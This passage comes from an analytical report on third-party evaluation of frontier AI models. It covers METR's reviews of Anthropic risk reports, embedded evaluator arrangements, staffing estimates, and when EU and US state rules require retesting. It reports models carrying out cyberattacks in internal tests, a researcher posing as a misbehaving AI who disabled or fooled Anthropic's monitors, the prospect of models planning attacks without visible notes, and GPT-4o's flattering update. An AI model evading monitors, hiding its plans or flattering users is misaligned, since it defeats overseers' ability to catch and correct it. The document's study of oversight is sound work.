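Anthropic spent the first 30 of those days on its own report. If METR received the report when it came out, it had the other 67 days to read it, write the review and let Anthropic check the text. The work may have taken much less time. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions.

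### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic did so because of recent security incidents, in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

METR's best guess was that "low" was correct, mainly because it judged that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. They also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

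A second group of experts could read the same 186 pages and reach a different conclusion. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could check one by one. Until they do, evaluators will spend much of their time working out what a company is arguing and what would count as evidence against it.

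Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. An AI review is presumably much faster than METR's, but it can't replace an independent review when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

### Which findings outlast a model?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case for low misalignment risk into several claims, and a new model affects some of them more than others. The table's last column is an inference from what each claim depends on.

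| Anthropic's claim | What it depends on | After a new release |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | What the model can do without anyone noticing | Needs new tests |
| Experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely | Anthropic's history | Still applies, with one more model as evidence |
| The training process is somewhat unlikely to have caused it | How Anthropic trained these models | Needs a check of what changed |
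| The alignment assessment makes it unlikely | Tests of these models | Needs new tests |
| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment | Monitoring, restricted environments and code review | Applies if the new model is no better at getting around them |

METR's agreement depended mostly on the reason in the first row. A more capable model weakens that reason immediately, even if nothing else at Anthropic changes. But METR's criticism of the monitoring will remain relevant until Anthropic improves it. An old review can therefore still be a useful list of problems after its overall conclusion is out of date.

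In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers tested Anthropic's monitoring by spending weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find such an attack very hard. The software's weaknesses don't depend on which model is newest, but this judgment does, because a later model might be able to plan the same attack without writing its plan down.

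Anthropic has tried to make its assessments last longer. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion about Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. This could save a lot of repeated work, since the next Opus model came out only 27 days after METR's review. It is also risky, because somebody has to decide whether a new model is similar enough, and Anthropic's own August report lists the possibility that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly as models grow.

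METR has also tried assessing companies over a fixed period. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. This approach is better for studying misalignment inside a company than reviewing each product, because the models that staff use may never go on sale.

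### What happens while evaluators work

Some of METR's reviews have been much faster. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 is dated 11 February 2026. METR received a revised version on 3 March and published reviews of both versions on 12 March (METR, 2026). That was 29 days after the first version and 35 days after Opus 4.6's release, exactly halfway through the model's time as the newest Opus.

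METR's review of another Anthropic report from February appeared on 8 May, 92 days after the release of Opus 4.6 and 22 days after Opus 4.7 had replaced it. Anthropic argued in the report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found serious problems with the evidence, including a staff survey with too few participants, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

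By May, though, METR had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in any important field, so METR accepted the conclusion. The delay had improved the evidence, but some of it existed only because people had been using the model for three months, which is also how they would have found out if the model had been dangerous.

Delay was more of a problem in the autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. SiliconANGLE describes the threshold for this kind of risk as AI progress at double its pace before AI began to speed it up. In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached it. METR's review came 113 days after the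 date it concerned, although an early warning should leave time to prepare.

### Testing before a release

Outside evaluators can also start testing a model before customers get it. OpenAI says it has supported this kind of testing since GPT-4 and that, for GPT-5 in 2025, it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks.

METR felt it had too little time to test two earlier models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR had to test them more quickly than o1. METR thought the models could have scored higher if it had put more effort into elicitation, or finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance. A rushed test of dangerous abilities is therefore likely to make a model look safer than it is. METR added that testing before release isn't enough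 on its own to manage the risks.

Evaluators can start earlier if they accept an unfinished model. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of o3 and then the final launch candidates, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Early access gives testers time to set up their software and find problems. They still have to repeat the important tests on the final version, since more training may have changed the results.

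The same happened in 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* (scheming means a model secretly pursues its own goals) lists an assessment of the model for deception and sabotage, including comparisons with pre-release checkpoints. The assessment is dated 9 July, the day of general release and 13 days after the limited preview opened.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can no longer veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more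 limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two develop tools for studying what happens inside AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

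Starting an assessment earlier doesn't shorten it, but embedding the evaluators in the company can. Suppose an evaluator needs six weeks: two to get access and documents, three to test and write, and one for the company's check. If the evaluator starts four weeks before a release, the result arrives two weeks after it. A team that already works inside the company can skip most of the first two weeks, so it needs about four weeks and can deliver its result on release day with the same start date. The other four weeks are harder to shorten, and the company's check may take longer because an embedded team sees more secrets.

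METR's first assessment with high access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), supports both parts of this argument. It appeared on 5 November, so it described the company as it had been at most five weeks earlier, compared with 14 weeks for the misalignment review. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them relied on redacted evidence.

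Readers therefore got a more recent assessment that they were less able to check. This matters because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Outsiders who doubt a CMIP analysis can download the data and repeat it, whereas readers of METR's review have to trust METR's judgement.

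Gyges (2026) answers no to the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Some METR staff also have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR accepts free use of the companies' models for research but does not take their money.

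The objection about legal powers seems right, but the one about independence is harder to judge. METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and suggested that the company may have missed its own warning threshold, so these ties don't prevent serious criticism. They might still soften some criticisms, and the redactions make that hard for outsiders to assess.

### How many teams would it take?

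Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small for the job. A simple formula gives an idea of how many teams would be enough:

*teams needed = reviews per year × weeks per review ÷ weeks a team works per year*

Suppose four developers each release a model every eight weeks, which makes 26 releases a year. If each review takes one team six weeks, reviewing them all takes 156 team-weeks. If each team works 46 weeks a year, that requires about 3.4 teams.

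Real figures can replace most of these assumptions. The three developers in the 2026 release table released a model every 16 days on average, or 23 a year, and since September the rate has been closer to 37 a year. METR's sabotage review took 29 days (4.1 weeks) from the date of the first version, and its misalignment review took 67 days (9.6 weeks) from publication.

| What the teams review | Reviews per year | Weeks per review | Teams needed |
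|---|---|---|---|
| Every release, invented figures | 26 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Every release, average pace in 2026 | 23 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Every release, average pace in 2026 | 23 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Every release, pace since September | 37 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| New generations only | 5 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Four companies, one report every three to six months | 8–16 | 9.6 | 1.7–3.3 |

Three people wrote the October review. With teams of that size, even the most demanding row requires only 23 people. That would be two-thirds of METR's staff, who also run its time-horizon tests and build software, but it is small for an industry this large.

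These estimates may be too high, because the reviewers probably did other work during those weeks. But a full assessment would take more work than these reviews, which both assessed a report Anthropic had already written. The October review covered only one section and included no new tests. Anthropic's arrangement with METR uses six people, so the same arrangement at four companies would need 24. OpenAI spreads this load across four organisations, but each has to learn how the company's systems work.

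With more teams, evaluators could cover more models, but each review would take just as long. A 67-day review would usually still be under way when a company like Anthropic released its next model.

Reviewing only major changes reduces the workload most. If one release in four counts as major, the number of teams needed in the invented example falls from 3.4 to 0.85. The "new generations" row counts a release as major when a developer's product line reaches a new whole version number. Four models qualify in just over nine months: Fable 5, Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

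The problem with this rule is that developers choose the version numbers. It would have skipped Fable 5.2, which more than doubled its predecessor's score on a robotics test. It would also have skipped Model 2, which Anthropic had not released publicly, although its staff were using it to write software and generate training data.

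## Safety laws and company frameworks: when a changed AI model must be tested again

Regulators and developers use version numbers, dates, releases, substantial modifications, capability thresholds and incidents to decide when an AI model needs another assessment. Under almost all of their rules, the developer judges whether a change is large enough to require one.

### Laws and the EU Code

| Rule | In effect from | Main triggers | Who judges a change |
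|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 (the legal duties it supports) | Release, material change, incident, six months | Developer, reporting to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Release, substantial modification | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Release, substantial modification | Developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Release, substantial modification | Developer, with an outside auditor checking compliance |

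The EU has the most detailed schedule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. The Code is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

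A developer that follows the Code carries out a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It identifies the risks, tests the model, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. If it later has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk, it must repeat the parts of the assessment that no longer hold. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, new uses, a serious incident and much better test methods. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. It must also list in advance the conditions under which its case would fail, which makes it harder to explain a problem away later.

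The Code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, poses no more risk than one they have already assessed, or will have a more capable successor within a month. If Anthropic released a more capable model every 40 days, its average pace in 2026, the exception for an upcoming successor would apply about three-quarters of the time. This would matter little, because the successor needs its own assessment. But an older model that many customers still use gets no six-monthly check once it is no longer among the developer's most capable.

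The American laws are less specific. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't prescribe any tests or define a substantial modification. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and must comply with that framework.

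The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, uses the same trigger. A large developer that violates its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The state office in charge can also add reporting requirements, so New York could tighten its rules without a new law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly independent audit, which goes further than the other two states' laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, but does not have to test any models. The start date for Illinois's transparency reports is less clear. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives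 2028, but the act sets that date only for the framework and the audits.

All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. None explicitly requires a new test afterwards. In the EU, an incident can trigger a full reassessment.

The state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A developer that matches those models' abilities with less computing could fall outside the state laws.

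### What the companies promise

Because the states require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, the details of those frameworks have legal consequences. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, new features that make an earlier safety report out of date, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. An internal group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

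Google DeepMind relies more on capability thresholds. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. If a model reaches such a level, the company reviews the case for its safety before launch. Anthropic relies more on a schedule. It produces a risk report every three to six months, in addition to the system card it publishes with each release.

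In 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had numerical triggers for retesting. Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Google DeepMind aimed to test after a sixfold increase or three months of further training. These triggers count small changes cumulatively. If each release raised effective compute by 50%, the fourth release would pass Anthropic's threshold and the fifth would pass Google DeepMind's. But effective compute is hard to estimate, and a model might gain a dangerous ability without much more of it.

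### What counts as a new model?

A climate modelling centre gives each new version of its model a new name in CMIP's archive. AI companies also rename new versions, but the names have little legal meaning in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the stage that builds its general abilities. Anything the same developer later makes from that run counts as the same model, so two products with different version numbers could be one model in law.

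According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), an earlier draft would have allowed a developer's own modifications to create a new model. In the final version, only another company's changes can do so. As a rough guide, the other company takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training computation to modify the model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵.

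A material change to the same model still triggers a full assessment under the Code, so developers can't use the broad definition to avoid retesting. The definition mostly means a developer updates one set of documents instead of starting again with each product.

In the three states, updates can also turn a model into a frontier model, because the computation used for each update is added to the model's training total. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 10²⁵ for each update, the third update brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The state laws then apply to that version, although they didn't apply to the first.

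### One developer's year

This example follows a hypothetical large developer in 2028, when every rule in the first table is in force. It has signed the EU Code, sells its models in all four places, and trains each with enough computation for all the rules to apply. During the year it releases two new models, updates the first one four times and gives it new tools once. The last column shows what would happen if the developer used OpenAI's 2025 framework.

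| Event | EU Code | State laws | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: releases model A | Full assessment | Transparency report | Covered |
| March: update makes A cheaper to run, with the same abilities | Lighter tests at most | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| May: update makes A's tone friendlier | Full assessment if its tendencies change materially | Developer decides | Probably nothing |
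| June: A can now control a web browser | Full assessment if this materially changes what A can do | Unclear | Covered if the old safety report no longer applies |
| August: update makes A much better at hacking | Full assessment | Probably a transparency report | Covered |
| October: update improves A slightly | Lighter tests at most | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| December: releases model B | Full assessment | Transparency report | Covered |

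The browser is the hardest case for the state laws. It could make A considerably more dangerous, but the developer may not have changed the model itself, so the developer could argue that there is no modified version to report. The Code avoids this problem by listing additional tools as a possible reason for a new assessment.

If the browser counts as a material change, the developer must do four full assessments under the Code, or five if the friendlier tone counts too. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Four rounds of that length would take 16 weeks, and testing all seven events would take 28, although the developer can reuse results that still apply. The developer never reaches the six-month deadline because the assessments in June, August and December come first. The deadline would matter more to a developer that made few changes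 or judged most of them immaterial.

A schedule like Anthropic's would produce two to four risk reports during the year, whatever the developer released. Under Google DeepMind's approach, the August update would probably matter most, because a large gain in hacking ability could bring A close to a threshold.

The Illinois auditor could question the developer's decisions, such as whether the May update was a substantial modification. But an audit the following January would take place eight months after the update, when B had already replaced A as the newest model.

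### Models that only the developer uses

Release is an imperfect starting point because a model can cause harm before any customer has access to it. Staff may let it write code, run experiments or help train its successor, as with Anthropic's Model 2. Some models may never be released, so a rule that applied only at release would never cover them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

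In the state laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a transparency report. But a large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of these risks every three months, so one that made no assessment in that period would seem to have nothing to send. Developers can propose a different schedule, which New York and Illinois must first accept, while California requires only written notice.

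According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, lawmakers made these summaries confidential and removed the risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements. Outsiders can therefore compare released models but not internal ones, which may be the most capable.

In the EU, internal use counts as putting a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that other internal use is exempt. It is debatable whether using one model to build the next is "essential" to the eventual product. The Commission may still know that the model exists, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that training will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which can be before training starts.

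The company frameworks cover somewhat more than the laws do. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only its staff use, if those agents are a substantial advance on earlier systems. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included Model 2.

OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra as a limited preview to selected security customers. That preview would have counted as deployment under the state laws' definition unless its main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. The EU's duties begin when a model first becomes available on the EU market, so a preview for American customers alone would not start them.

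### Test every version, or only large changes?

Small updates can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, which is the main reason to test every version. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said one likely cause was that it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model.

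The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results looked good. None of the company's pre-release tests measured flattery, so repeating them would not have helped. A rule requiring more testing would have worked only if someone had thought to test for flattery.

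The newer rules might not have caught the problem either. The state laws concern catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Code covers "harmful manipulation", but mainly the deliberate targeting of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Code's requirement to keep monitoring a model after release, for example through user feedback, seems more useful here, because users noticed the flattery within days.

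The case for testing only large changes is that evaluators are scarce, and testing harmless updates takes their time away from models with new abilities. Long tests could also discourage developers from making small improvements, including safety fixes.

A developer can combine the two approaches by running a quick automated test on every version and a full assessment only on versions that look suspicious. Suppose the developer makes 40 small updates a year, two of which cause a serious problem. A full assessment takes a team four weeks and always finds the problem. A quick test takes one working day, catches 80% of the bad updates and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

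| | Full assessments | Team-weeks | Bad updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment of every update | 40 | 160 | 0 |
| Quick test first | 5.4 on average | 30 | 0.4 on average |
| No tests of small updates | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With these invented figures, testing in two stages takes less than a fifth of the time and misses one bad update every two and a half years. This could be worthwhile if the developer can withdraw an update quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It is much less attractive if a single failure could be catastrophic, or if people can download the model and keep the faulty version. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 80% detection rate, which would have been close to zero for a problem like GPT-4o's flattery.

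The Code includes a filter of this kind, which lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different dangers and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

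The reference must be a model that has completed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. This prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed. If each update gained one point on a benchmark and the developer compared it only with the previous version, ten updates could add ten points without any one looking important. The gain would soon be obvious in a comparison with a fixed reference. But the filter still depends on what the developer measures and already knows. An update like GPT-4o's might pass it, unless the developer treated its testers' doubts as evidence of greater risk.
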